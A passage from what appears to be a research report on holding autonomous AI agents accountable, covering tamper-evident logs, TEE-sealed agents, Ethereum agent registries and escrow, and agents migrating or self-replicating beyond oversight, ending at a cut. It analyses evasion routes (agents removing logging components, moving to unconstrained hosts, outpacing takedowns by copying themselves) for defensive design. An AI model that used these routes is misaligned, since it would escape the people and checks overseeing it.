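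Suppose a log has eight entries. The operator hashes each one to get h1 to h8. It then hashes these in pairs, so h1 and h2 give h12, h3 and h4 give h34, and so on. It pairs the results again to get h1234 and h5678, and combines those two into a single hash, called the root. Changing any entry would change the root. The operator signs the root and publishes it.

Entry 6 is B's €35 order. To confirm that it is in the log, an auditor hashes the entry to get h6, then needs only three more hashes from the operator.

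| The operator supplies | The auditor computes |
|---|---|
| h5 | h56, from h5 and h6 |
| h78 | h5678, from h56 and h78 |
| h1234 | The root, from h1234 and h5678 |

If the result matches the signed root, the order is in the log. To produce a false proof, the operator would have to find two different inputs with the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the log can have. If n is a power of two, a proof for a log of n entries needs log₂ n hashes. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total, however long the entries are.

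The auditor also needs to know that the operator hasn't rewritten older entries. Suppose the auditor kept h1234, the root from when the log had four entries. Once the log has eight, the operator supplies h5678, and the auditor combines it with h1234 and checks that the result matches the new root. If the operator had altered entry 2, the two wouldn't match. This is called a consistency proof, and it also stays short as the log grows.

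### Witnesses against a log with two histories

A dishonest operator could keep two logs, one with B's order for the company to read and one without it for the auditor. Each log would pass every check described so far. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), the designers of Certificate Transparency recognised this danger but left the method of comparing roots to future work. *NovaFabric* adopts a later proposal, in which independent witnesses sign each root before anyone relies on it.

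Each witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only if the operator supplies a valid consistency proof between the two. An honest witness that has signed a root covering B's order will therefore refuse to sign any later root that omits it. The company and the auditor accept only roots with enough witness signatures.

The number of signatures readers should require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. Suppose there are n witnesses and readers require k signatures. Two conflicting roots need 2k signatures, so at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses and three required signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough to support two histories. With four required signatures, it would take three. Requiring four also makes the log easier to interrupt, because readers can't accept new roots if two witnesses are offline.

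The operator can instead publish its roots on a blockchain, where everyone can read the same ledger. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) does this for records of agents' actions. In either case, the witnesses or validators confirm that there is only one history but don't check whether its entries are true.

### Refusing any action without a receipt

A log becomes part of a protocol-level constraint when the host refuses to act until it has proof that a record exists. For B's order, the process would be:

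1. B asks the payment service to pay Northway €35.
2. The service checks B's permissions and limits, then sends a record of the request and its decision to the log.
3. The log stores the record and returns a signed receipt.
4. The service checks the receipt and makes the payment.
5. The service adds a second record with the result.

The second record is necessary because the service might crash after step 3, leaving the log with an approved payment that never happened. An investigator who finds an approval without a result knows to check with the bank. If the service paid first and recorded the payment afterwards, a crash could leave a payment with no record.

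The order of these steps adds delay. A computer first holds new data in temporary memory, which a power failure erases, and writing it to permanent storage takes longer. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured the difference on an Apple M4 Pro computer.

| When the caller gets an answer | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| After the decision, with no record | 0.9 microseconds | About 1.7 million |
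| After a signed record, not yet in permanent storage | 141.9 microseconds | About 27,000 |
| After the record is in permanent storage | 16.0 milliseconds | About 242 |

A delay of 16 milliseconds hardly matters for a payment. But a host with 10,000 agents, each making a request every ten seconds, would receive 1,000 requests a second, about four times what this prototype could store. Adding processor threads didn't help, because the prototype writes all its records in a single sequence. A host could reserve the slower method for irreversible actions and accept the small risk of losing a record when an agent only reads a file.

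These figures come from an independent researcher's prototype that applies one fixed rule on one machine. Beshane acknowledges that the software released for an earlier version did not reproduce that version's reported performance. The new version makes narrower claims. Its results are a reasonable guide to the overhead of permanent storage on one computer, but not to the delay in contacting a log on another machine.

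The log in this design can issue a signed receipt for a record before adding the record to a tree. The receipt's holder can later demand the record and a proof that it is in the tree. If the operator can't produce them, the receipt is evidence against the operator, but only if someone has kept it and asks. Sealing 100,000 records into a signed tree took 97 milliseconds, and checking that a record was in it took about 4 microseconds.

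A strict rule also makes the log a single point of failure. Beshane's prototype stops accepting requests if it fails to write a record. On a host that worked this way, an attacker could halt every agent by disabling the log. Allowing unrecorded actions during a failure would be worse, because an agent or attacker with something to hide would then have a reason to cause a failure. The host could instead accept receipts from any of several independent logs, but an auditor would then have to check them all.

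Receipts can also connect actions on different hosts. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), a completed action produces a signed receipt that a later action may require. For example, a payment service could refuse to pay for a delivery unless it has a receipt for the matching order. An agent that avoided the log when it placed the order could not complete the purchase through that service.

### An agent sealed in a TEE

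Hosts and investigators can record much less when an agent runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE). Hu and Rong argue that monitoring and activity logs fail there because even the machine's administrator can't observe the agent. In *Sovereign Agents*, however, they had described such an agent as still auditable through its records on a blockchain. Both statements can be true if those records cover only part of what the agent does. A public blockchain shows the payments an agent makes on it, but not which files the agent reads or whom it emails.

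There are good reasons to keep the rest secret. An agent that answers medical questions has its users' health data in memory. Anyone who could read an agent's wallet key could take its money, and a company would be unlikely to use a trading agent if competitors could read its strategy. The aim is therefore to make enough of the agent's conduct visible without giving everyone access to everything.

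| Method | What it can reveal | What its users have to trust | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging component in the attested software | The agent's requests before encryption | The hardware and the logging code | Actions that bypass the component |
| Logged network exit | The address, time and size of each transfer | Whoever runs the exit | The contents of encrypted traffic |
| Disclosure to a named auditor | The contents of the log, to the auditor only | The auditor and whoever writes the log | Anything that is not in the log |
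| Proofs about hidden data | The answer to a particular question | The proof system and the source of the data | Anything nobody thought to ask |

A logging component can provide the most detail. It sits inside the TEE between the agent and the network, and forwards a request only after an outside log has returned a receipt. Remote attestation lets outsiders confirm that the component was there at the start. The agent must be unable to modify the component, because an agent that rewrites its own code might otherwise remove it. The machine's owner can cut the connection to the log, but this also stops the agent from acting.

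The owner might also restart the agent from a copy of its memory and storage made before its latest actions. Beshane's prototype doesn't protect against this. Witnesses can, because they would refuse to sign a history missing entries they had already seen, but they can't help if the owner never runs the logging component. After the attacks of 2025, someone with a vulnerable processor could forge a report that the component was present, so such reports are most reliable when they come from machines held by a known data centre.

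A logged network exit doesn't depend on the TEE's report. The host sends all traffic through a gateway that records its destination, time and size. If the agent sends 600 encrypted bytes to a bank, however, the record doesn't show whether it checked a balance or made a transfer. The gateway could decrypt the traffic, but its operator could then read users' data and the agent's passwords. Even without decryption, investigators can use the gateway's record to check the logging component. If the gateway recorded 50 connections to the bank and the internal log accounts for only 49, the internal log is incomplete.

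To disclose entries only to an auditor, the logging component encrypts each one with the auditor's public key. The public can still check the tree of hashes without being able to read the entries. The auditor might be a regulator, an accounting firm or a person the agent's users have chosen. Encryption doesn't ensure that the entries are accurate, so the auditor still needs attestation or another record to compare them with.

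A zero-knowledge proof can show that an agent followed a rule without revealing the underlying data. It could show, for example, that the payments in the agent's log for September totalled less than €5,000 and all went to approved suppliers. The proof has to refer to the log's signed root, because otherwise the agent could prove the statement about a different set of payments. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* accepts either a zero-knowledge proof or an attested report that an approved program produced the answer. Both work well for routine rules, but they are less useful after an accident, when investigators often don't know what to ask until they have read the records.

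For a sealed agent that handles money, the logging component with encrypted entries would be the most useful basis, though someone has to hold the decryption key. The network exit would provide an independent check.

### The danger of an access key

Anyone who steals the auditor's private key can read every entry encrypted with the matching public key, however old. The auditor could also misuse the key, and a government could demand the records of its critics. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents do much of what people now do for themselves, information about agents may amount to information about their users.

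A stolen key to the log is much less dangerous than a stolen key to the TEE's memory, which would let a thief copy the wallet key and take the money. This is true only if the logging component removes passwords and private keys before it writes an entry. The component can also switch to a new encryption key every month, so that a thief who steals one month's key can't read entries from other months.

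Another safeguard is to divide the key among several holders. Suppose there are five, and any three can decrypt an entry together. If each has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are compromised is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

A single holder would have a 5% chance. The improvement is smaller if all five use the same software or answer to the same court, because one flaw or order could affect them all. Dividing the key could also leave investigators unable to read the records when they need them, since three holders might lose their shares or refuse to help.

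Rules on access can limit misuse by honest institutions. Chan and colleagues suggest giving each party the least detail it needs, such as summary statistics or records without names. An investigator who wanted identifiable records would have to show a compelling need and might also have to get approval from an independent adjudicator. The key holders could require a log receipt for each such request before decrypting the records, so that their own conduct can be reviewed.

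### Revealing one entry or one value

Often nobody needs a key to the whole log. The company can give an investigator B's €35 order and the 640-byte proof that the order is in the log, while keeping the other 1,048,575 entries private. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of entries by default and lets the owner disclose entries one at a time.

*Mandato* (2026) applies the same idea to parts of an entry. The log contains a hash in place of a sensitive value, such as a customer's name. In a dispute, the company reveals the name and anyone can check it against the hash. The company can also delete personal data it no longer needs without changing the log, but nobody can then recover the deleted data from the hash.

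A plain hash doesn't conceal a value that is easy to guess, as Beshane points out. B's orders are at most €40, so there are only 4,000 possible amounts in whole cents. Anyone could hash all 4,000 and find the match. To prevent this, the company can add a long random number to each value before hashing it, and reveal that number only when it reveals the value.

These methods let whoever holds the data choose what to reveal. A company under investigation might refuse to reveal an entry or claim to have lost it. The hash proves that something is missing, but only an auditor with a copy can recover it.

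### Actions that never reached the log

A tamper-evident log can reveal that someone deleted an entry, but not that an action was never recorded. An intact log of a million payments therefore doesn't show that there were only a million. *Agent Flight Recorder* acknowledges this limit and lists completeness as something it does not try to achieve. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. That can hold for calls that pass through its checks, but not for calls an agent makes to the same service by another route.

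Testing for missing entries requires a record that the agent doesn't write. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao first turns this into a claim that an auditor can test: for every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, a person had given prior permission that named the recipient and the attachment.

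The agent, the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway that all external email has to pass through each keep a separate log. The auditor compares the three logs for each email.

| Email | Agent's log | Permission server's log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names a permission | A person approved it for this recipient and attachment | Meets the rule |
| tx-23 | Contains only a confirmation from the chat window | Contains no matching permission | Breaks the rule |
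| tx-31 | Names no permission | The firm lost the log for that hour | Undecidable |

The gateway's log records that both tx-19 and tx-23 went out. One proven violation is enough to refute the firm's claim about March. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every relevant delivery in the gateway's log with a permission. Zhao also observes that a draft IETF standard for agents requires seven fields in each audit record but leaves out details such as an email's recipient. The auditor couldn't settle this claim using a log with only those fields.

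The gateway helps only if the agent has no other way to send data out, such as uploading the attachment to a website. A host can block the other routes it knows about, but it can't use the log to prove that it has found them all.

The service that receives an agent's request can also supply independent records. In the system described in *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), Northway would sign a receipt for B's order with its own key. The receipt contains hashes of the order and the reply, encrypted with the company's public key. Northway publishes the receipt on a witnessed log, where the company can find it. B can't forge or alter the receipt because it doesn't have Northway's signing key. It also can't redirect the receipt to someone else, because B's signed permission contains the company's encryption key.

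This could work even if B runs in a TEE, since Northway has to read the order to fill it. For an agent without an owner, the permission could name an auditor's encryption key instead. But Figuera acknowledges that services currently have no incentive to issue receipts, and that a service could collude with the agent's operator. An agent that deals only with services outside the system leaves no receipts.

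The receipts also reveal some information to anyone who reads the public log. The unencrypted part identifies the service's signing key and contains a hash of the agent's permission, so a reader could count how often the holder of one permission contacted a clinic, but could not read the requests.

### What a true record leaves unexplained

The log entry for B's €35 order is the same whether the company was short of paper, hostile text on a website prompted the order, or an employee gets a commission from Northway. If the log also includes the text B had read, an investigator may be able to find any hostile text. A record of B's reasoning might also help, but B's model generates that record, which may omit what actually led to the order.

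Records of human approval have the same limitation. In Zhao's example, the log shows that tx-23 was confirmed under a user's account, but not what the user understood or intended. A pattern such as twenty €39 orders in one week, each just below B's limit, would give an auditor good reason to ask the company for an explanation. The auditor would then need evidence from outside the log to check the explanation.

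## Ethereum's draft standards for agents as a worked case

Two Ethereum Requests for Comments (ERCs), documents that propose common designs for smart contracts, show how the three kinds of constraint could work together on one host. ERC-8004 sets up public registries in which people list and rate agents. ERC-8183 describes a smart contract that holds the payment for a job in escrow until a named evaluator approves the work. Hu and Rong present ERC-8004 as a response to the accountability gap and ERC-8183 to the incapacitation gap.

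### The three registries

Anyone can read ERC-8004's registries, but permission to write to them varies. The table draws on the standard itself, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, and on a more recent guide to the contracts, Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*.

| Registry | What it records | Who can write | Who can respond or dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A number for the agent and a link to a file with its name, description and service addresses | Anyone can add an agent; after that, only its owner or the owner's appointed operators can change the entry | Nobody |
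| Reputation | A rating, with optional labels and a link to details | Anyone except the agent's owner and operators | The reviewer can revoke the rating, and anyone can attach a reply |
| Validation | A request to check a piece of work, and a result from 0 to 100 | The owner or an operator names a validator, and only that validator can answer | The validator can answer again, but nobody can appeal |

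The identity entry is a token that the owner can sell or give away. The registry shows which file belongs to which number, but the draft standard acknowledges it can't guarantee that the advertised services work or are harmless. An owner can prove control of the website named in the file, but doesn't have to.

Hu and Rong write that this registry "constitutes agent-hood". A critic in the Ethereum Magicians forum thread *ERC-8004* objects that the registry is really a list of service addresses, since nothing in the standard defines an agent. Another commenter there points out that the entry does not include the agent's model, so an owner could replace the model with a much worse one and keep the number and all its ratings.

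A validator might rerun the work, check a mathematical proof of the computation or check a hardware report. The registry stores the result, but each validation service has to set its own penalties for false answers.

### The escrow contract

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, give each job a client who pays, a provider who does the work and an evaluator who judges it. The contract allows only these changes of state:

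| Current state | Action | Who can take it | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Pay the agreed price into escrow | Client | Funded |
| Open | Cancel | Client | Rejected |
| Funded | Submit the work | Provider | Submitted |
| Funded or Submitted | Reject | Evaluator | Rejected |
| Submitted | Approve | Evaluator | Completed |
| Funded or Submitted | Claim a refund after the deadline | Anyone | Expired |

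On completion, the provider receives the money in escrow, minus any fees. On rejection or expiry, the client gets the full amount back. The client can't withdraw the money once it is in escrow, which protects a provider who has started work.

The client can also attach a hook, a second contract that runs before and after most of these actions. A hook can block an action beforehand or undo it afterwards. For example, it could block the client's payment if the provider's ratings are too low. A faulty hook could freeze a job, so the standard doesn't apply hooks to refunds after the deadline.

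Hooks are better at blocking actions than at making anyone act. In one of Crapis and colleagues' examples, a client hires an agent, the provider, to exchange one currency for another. The hook sends the client's money to the provider and prevents the provider from submitting the job until it has deposited the new currency. If the client hands over 1,000 USDC and pays a fee of 5, and the provider disappears, the refund after the deadline covers only the fee. The client also gets back only the fee if the evaluator rejects the job after the deposit, because the hook then returns the new currency to the provider.

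### One job from registration to payment

Suppose the company's purchasing agent, A, needs a Finnish supplier's catalogue translated into English. It finds a translation agent, T, whose owner is anonymous. The price is 40 USDC, and the evaluator is E, a service that checks translations.

| Step | Constraint that acts | Party still trusted |
|---|---|---|
| T's owner registers T | Transparency: the entry is public. Verification: changes need the owner's key | The owner, for the truth of the file |
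| A reads T's ratings | Transparency | The reviewers |
| A creates the job and names T, E, a deadline and a hook | Verification: the contract will take instructions only from the addresses with the right roles | The hook's author |
| T proposes 40 USDC, and A pays it into escrow | Verification: the hook checks T's ratings. Resource limit: A can lose no more than 40 on this job | The reviewers and the hook's author |
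| T translates the catalogue and submits a hash of the file | Verification: T can't later claim to have submitted a different file | T, for handing over the file |
| E reads the translation and approves it | Verification: payment needs E's approval | E |
| A rates T | Transparency | A, for an honest rating |

Gas also limits the computation at every step that changes the ledger. The other resource limits are modest, since A could create a hundred such jobs. A cap on A's total spending has to be built into its wallet.

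The public record has a drawback for the client too. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* points out that anyone can list all the ratings one address has given an agent and link them. A competitor who knew A's address could learn which services the company uses and how often.

Users of the contract also have to trust its administrator. In the sample code that Crapis and colleagues provide, an administrator can replace the contract's code, including the rules for releasing the money. The administrator also approves hooks and sets the fees. The code caps the combined fees at 100% of the payment and applies the rate in force when E approves, so a dishonest administrator could raise the fees after T had done the work and take the whole 40 USDC. A court could order a known administrator to intervene, but the escrow rules are then secure only while that person keeps control of the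 key. Developers who adopt the standard can leave these powers out.

The sample code also differs from the standard in ways that matter for A. The standard requires A to state the price it expects when it pays, so that the payment fails if the price has changed. The code omits this check, so T could raise the price from 40 to 400 just before the payment, and the contract would take 400 if A had authorised it to withdraw that much. The standard lets a hook block the choice of a provider, but the code never calls the hook when a client adds a provider to an existing job. A should therefore have the hook check T's ratings at the payment stage.

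### A false evaluator

Suppose T submits gibberish and offers E half the fee to approve it. The contract releases the money, and A has no appeal, because the standard has no procedure for disputes. E could also side with A and reject a good translation after both have read it, leaving A with the translation and the refund. Doing nothing would have the same result, because anyone can trigger A's refund after the deadline.

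The sample code adds an incentive to approve bad work, since it pays the evaluator's fee only on approval. With a fee of 2%, E earns 0.80 USDC by approving T's work and nothing by rejecting it. Paying the same fee for either decision would remove this incentive.

The evaluator can be a smart contract that accepts only a valid zero-knowledge proof. This works for jobs such as running a specified model on specified data, but no proof can establish that a translation reads well.

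In the forum thread *ERC-8183*, one developer suggests another remedy, in which evaluators put up a deposit that they forfeit for bad decisions. Software would assign them to jobs pseudo-randomly, with larger deposits giving a higher chance of selection. This would make it harder for a client to pick an accomplice, but an accomplice who had put up half of all the deposits would still get about half the jobs. Someone would also have to decide which decisions were bad, so the scheme needs a dispute procedure, which the standard lacks.

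Another developer in that thread tested an evaluator that has three AI models review the work. Two approved it and one found the evidence insufficient. The resulting score of 0.667 was below the threshold, so the evaluator rejected the job. Using several models guards against a mistake by one of them, though hidden instructions in the submitted file might mislead all three.

The ledger also shows little about why an evaluator approved something. The standard allows a reason, usually as a hash, but doesn't require one. A participant in the thread asked whether there were plans to standardise what evaluators attest to. Without such a standard, someone reviewing E's record could count its approvals but not tell whether E had read the translations.

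### A bought reputation

T's owner can't rate T from the account that owns it, but can do so from new accounts. Suppose T has five honest ratings of 20 each, and its owner adds 50 ratings of 95 from new accounts. T's average rises from 20 to about 88, enough to pass a hook that requires 80.

An earlier version of ERC-8004 required the agent to sign a permission for each reviewer. An owner could still give permission to accomplices, and Ethereum acknowledged that fake reputations remained possible. The current contracts calculate an average only for a list of reviewers that the caller supplies. This helps if A's hook lists reviewers that the company trusts, but not if the hook's author lists everyone who has rated T.

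Quicknode, which runs a website for browsing the registries, gives less weight to ratings from accounts with little history. An attacker can get around this by using older accounts, but has to prepare or buy them first.

A stricter hook could count only ratings from clients who had paid for a job through the escrow contract. But the sample code doesn't stop one person from acting as client, provider and evaluator. T's owner could create 50 jobs of 40 USDC, approve them all and get the money back each time, minus fees. With a platform fee of 1%, the 50 jobs would cost 20 USDC plus gas. Much as with split spending limits, the protection depends on how much it costs to pose as someone else.

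Someone can also buy an identity that already has ratings. When the token changes owners, the contract deletes the agent's payment address and the new owner has to prove control of a new one, but the ratings stay. RNWY's *Agent8*, a profile on a site that tracks agents, shows an entry that had about 1,200 reviews and had changed owners six times. The transfers may be innocent, and RNWY cautions that its flags don't show intent. As a precaution, a hook could still ignore ratings from before the latest transfer.

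### An agent that never registers

Hu and Rong argue that ERC-8004 makes unidentified action "substrate-impossible", because an unregistered agent can't build up a reputation, pass validation or be discovered. This is true of reputation and validation within the registries, which accept ratings and validation requests only for registered agents. The claim about discovery is weaker, since an unregistered agent could advertise on X or on its own website.

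T could also do nearly everything else on Ethereum without registering, including holding and sending money, trading and creating smart contracts. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, observes that software-controlled addresses can already use financial services on blockchains without the checks a bank makes before opening an account. T could even do the translation job under ERC-8183, which requires only the provider's address and recommends a link to ERC-8004. It could also rate other agents. The first version of *ERC-8004*, by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), required every participant to register, but a later version dropped this requirement for clients.

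The claim therefore holds only for functions that check registration. A's hook could require registration, which would prevent T from receiving A's payment through that job. For the claim to hold across the whole blockchain, validators would have to reject every transaction from an unregistered address. They can't tell whether a person or an agent controls an address, so human users would have to register too.

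Even that rule would have little effect on an anonymous owner, because registering doesn't require a name. Registration provides a number to which people can attach ratings, which helps others decide whether to hire T, but it doesn't give T's victims anyone to sue. Hu and Rong consider it an advantage that the standards work without identifying a human, and concede that the standards govern only agents that opt into them. But if nobody is answerable for T, most of the accountability gap remains.

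ERC-8183 does little more to close the incapacitation gap. E can withhold one payment, but T keeps running. Withheld payments could stop T only if it depended on escrowed jobs to pay its rent and its clients chose strict evaluators. Hu and Rong summarise the combined system as one in which identity gates reputation, reputation gates commerce, and commerce requires attestation. But reputation is a condition of commerce only if the client attaches a hook that requires it, and the client can provide the attestation because the standard allows it to act as evaluator.

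### Status and use

The standards website labels ERC-8183 a draft. Sources disagree about the status of ERC-8004. Quicknode says it became final in early 2026, but Hu and Rong still described it as a draft in May. Their description fits better with Chain.Love's report that the Validation Registry is still under revision. Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* lists contracts for identity and reputation only. The Validation Registry's incomplete state weakens one of Hu and Rong's arguments, which relies on it to check the work of agents sealed in TEEs.

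Xia and colleagues found that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards specifically for agents were final, and that developers often deploy drafts. The company RNWY reports that ERC-8004's contracts have been running on Ethereum's main network since 29 January 2026. In its guide to the standard, it counts more than 24,000 registrations in the first week.

*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a post on the research forum ethresear.ch, later put the total at about 200,000 registrations on at least 23 blockchains, with about 194,000 ratings. There are fewer agents than registrations, since the post's author has one agent with three entries. Each entry has its own ratings, and nothing on the ledger proves that the three belong to the same agent.

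Registrations are also weak evidence of use. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis on the same forum, found that a small share of owners held a large share of the agents, and that activity was similarly uneven. Agents rarely rated one another. Most ratings came from ordinary single-key accounts, which could belong to people or software.

Some ratings plainly have nothing to do with completed work. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a score of 80 with the comment that the agent's makers are "going to change the industry". Quicknode also records a score of 81, given to another agent two days later for a design that "shows maturity and long-term vision". Neither review mentions a job or a payment. In June, also on Quicknode, a reviewer gave an agent 86 after reading its profile and checking that it responded. These examples are too few to estimate the rate of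 false reviews, which would be difficult to measure because the registry doesn't require a rating to refer to a job.

The evidence on ERC-8183 consists of announcements and tests, and it includes no count of paid jobs. World Chain, a blockchain that verifies that its users are human, adopted the standard in March 2026. EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents* explains that jobs there can restrict the client and evaluator roles to verified people. This would make it more expensive for T's owner to hire T through 50 false clients. The developer of the three-model evaluator had put it on Base's main network and was offering to test it with a live job contract. The deposit scheme was still on a test network, and its team was preparing for an outside audit.

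## When agents can move to a host without the constraints

The escrow contract enforces its rules only on jobs that go through it. If clients in one marketplace require registration, the owner of the translation agent T can offer translations in one where clients don't. This is enforcement migration, and it makes a constraint's effect depend on what an agent loses by leaving.

Suppose T earns 1,000 USDC a month in a marketplace that requires registration and a public log, and could earn 300 in one that requires neither. T's owner does better by keeping it in the first marketplace as long as the rules cost less than 700 a month. If they cost 50, T stays. But if 900 of the 1,000 comes from a fraud that the rules would prevent, staying brings in only 100, and the owner will move T. The agents that lose most from a rule are the most likely to leave, and they include the ones the rule was meant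 to stop.

Restrictions can also encourage developers to build agents that are easier to move. Qu and colleagues point out that much of the risk to a deployed agent comes from platforms, which can suspend its account or change their policies, so a developer who wants a steady income has a reason to build an agent that depends on no single platform. Hosts can move too. Hu and Rong give the example of Bitcoin mining, which shifted to more permissive countries after China banned it in 2021.

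### What holds an agent in place

An agent can take some of the things it needs to another host, but has to leave others behind.

| What the agent uses | What happens when it leaves | Hold on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model on its provider's servers | It keeps access only if the provider still accepts it | Strong |
| Fast hardware in a large data centre | It may have to use a smaller model or work more slowly | Moderate |
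| Customers and ratings | They usually stay with the marketplace | Strong |
| Bank and card payments | It still needs an identified account holder | Strong |
| Accounts on social media and other platforms | The platform can still suspend them | Strong |
| An open-weight model | It can run a copy on any machine with enough memory | Weak |
| A rented machine on a permissionless market | It can rent another without approval | Weak |
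| Cryptocurrency under its own key | It keeps the money, though some issuers can freeze their tokens | Weak |

How much these matter depends on the agent's business. An agent that freelances has a lot to lose because it needs a capable model and clients, while one that sends spam may need neither. Qu and colleagues observe that some companies that sell computing or access to models already accept cryptocurrency, so payment is also becoming less of a constraint.

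Constraints can still affect an agent after it has moved, if the people and services it deals with use constrained hosts. A bank can refuse a transfer from an unidentified agent wherever the agent runs. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of design fiction about agents whose owners have died, Hu and Fangting (2026) expect control to shift to the services an agent deals with. If nobody can delete an agent from a blockchain, websites can stop listing it, the issuers of dollar-backed tokens can freeze its money, and the services that supply outside data to smart contracts can refuse its requests. They compare this to quarantine. These measures work against an agent that needs the services, but an agent can do some kinds of harm without them.

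### How much computing is available

An agent that leaves the large clouds needs a machine that can run its model. Hu and Rong mention a compressed model with 27 billion weights running on a Mac Mini desktop computer. In the tests of cryptographic proofs described earlier, a model with 32.5 billion weights ran on a single GPU. One rented machine is enough for a model of this size. The total size of the permissionless markets therefore limits how many such agents can run there, but does not prevent the first one from running.

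Volunteers' machines can also handle much larger jobs together. Hu and Rong cite two models trained this way. A group of computers that anyone could join without permission used reinforcement learning to further train INTELLECT-2, which has 32 billion weights. Participants who did not have to trust one another trained Covenant-72B from scratch over the public internet. Covenant-72B has 72 billion weights, still far fewer than the 400.7 billion of Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that Meta trained in its own data centres.

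Prices matter because an agent that supports itself has to cover its costs. Hu and Rong say that moving is getting cheaper, but neither they nor Qu and colleagues compare permissionless markets with ordinary clouds on price or capacity. Without those figures, nobody can say how many agents could afford to move.

Qu and colleagues cite MiniMax's claim that its M2.5 model can run for about $1 an hour, or $24 a day. If an agent with those costs in the cloud earned $30 a day, it could move to a permissionless market and pay up to 25% more for computing without losing money. At 50% more, it would lose $6 a day and eventually run out of money. If the permissionless market were cheaper than the cloud, the agent would have a financial reason to move.

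### The race between new copies and removals

Qu and colleagues' level 3 agents survive by copying themselves to new machines. Their condition for persistence is

λ_spawn > λ_takedown,

where λ_spawn is the rate at which new working copies appear and λ_takedown is the rate at which hosts remove them.

Suppose there are 100 copies of an agent and hosts remove 10% of them each day. Each copy takes an average of eight days to earn the rent for another machine, obtain it and start a new copy on it. The 100 copies then produce 12.5 new ones a day and lose 10, so their number grows. If hosts introduce a four-day wait for new customers who order servers automatically, each copy takes an average of 12 days to start another.

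| Time to start another copy | New copies on the first day | Copies removed on the first day | Copies after 30 days | Copies after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 12.5 | 10 | 210 | 923 |
| 12 days | 8.3 | 10 | 60 | 22 |

The wait makes the number of copies fall instead of grow, although hosts remove them no faster than before. The turning point is ten days, the average lifetime of a copy. The wait would also delay honest customers who order servers automatically.

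The result changes if one market has no wait and its hosts rarely remove copies. Suppose computing there is so expensive that each copy needs 14 days to start another, but hosts remove only 5% of copies a day. The 100 copies would start about seven new ones a day and lose five, so their number would still grow, even though they start new copies more slowly than in either row of the table. A wait on the large clouds would not affect copies that had already moved to this market.

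The condition also assumes that hosts have to remove copies one at a time, which may not be true if the copies share money. In the three arrangements Qu and colleagues describe, each copy has its own wallet, all copies share one that the developer set up, or each keeps its own and pays part of its surplus into one shared with the developer. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. With a single shared wallet, the developer could leave every copy without funds by withdrawing the money, and a court that located the developer could order them to do so.

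However, Hu and Fangting point out that an agent on a blockchain only freezes when it can't pay for its next transaction. Anyone can revive it by sending it money, even decades later.

### What sanctions did to Tornado Cash

Nobody has yet observed this race with AI agents. The best evidence on how outside pressure affects a program that nobody can switch off comes from Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that hides who paid whom. On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, prohibited Americans from dealing with it. The Treasury alleged that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019.

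Two studies used public transaction records to measure the effect. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined Ethereum. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) examined Ethereum and two other blockchains on which Tornado Cash runs.

| | Brownworth and colleagues | Cristodaro and colleagues |
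|---|---|---|
| Blockchains | Ethereum | Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain, Polygon |
| End of data | December 2023 | June 2025 |
| Fall in weekly transactions | 72% on average | More than 90% within a month, on every chain |
| Money in the Ethereum pools | Above the earlier average, except in the pool for deposits of 100 ether | Down by more than two-thirds within 18 months |
| State of the contracts | Still working | Still working |

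The two figures for the fall in use are compatible if the larger one measures a drop from a peak. Cristodaro and colleagues write that Ethereum averaged more than 3,800 deposits a week before the sanctions. That would make over 500,000 deposits between January 2020 and August 2022, but they count only about 202,000 on Ethereum up to June 2025. Brownworth and colleagues' average of 1,184 a week before the sanctions fits that count much better, so their 72% is the safer estimate of the lasting fall on Ethereum.

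The disagreement about the pools is harder to resolve. If Cristodaro and colleagues counted deposits and withdrawals correctly, about 148,000 ether remained in the Ethereum pools in June 2025. They put the earlier total at more than 200,000 and report no later recovery, so a loss of two-thirds seems too large. Brownworth and colleagues' account is more plausible, but the pools still held less ether overall than before. The pool for deposits of 100 ether was about 4,300 ether below its earlier average, while the three smaller pools together gained about 2,400.

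The sanctions reduced use of Tornado Cash without changing its contracts. The main websites for using it went offline, and some exchanges blocked transactions connected with it. Cristodaro and colleagues add that major wallet programs disabled access or displayed warnings, and that some services that pass transactions to the blockchain refused to handle Tornado Cash transactions. A determined user could still call the contracts directly, but many people evidently depended on these websites and services.

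Use also collapsed on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, which have weaker ties to the United States. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest this happened because wallets use the same compliance software on several blockchains and users often move money through Ethereum first. If they are right, a program moved to another blockchain is still subject to constraints in the services that both blockchains share.

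This case is limited evidence about agents for two reasons. First, Cristodaro and colleagues could not observe how many users switched to other ways of hiding payments, so some of the fall may reflect such switching. Second, when some users leave a service like Tornado Cash, it hides the remaining ones less well, which gives them a reason to leave too. A translation agent that loses half its clients can still serve the others as well as before, so sanctions might reduce its business less.

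### How many block producers refused its transactions

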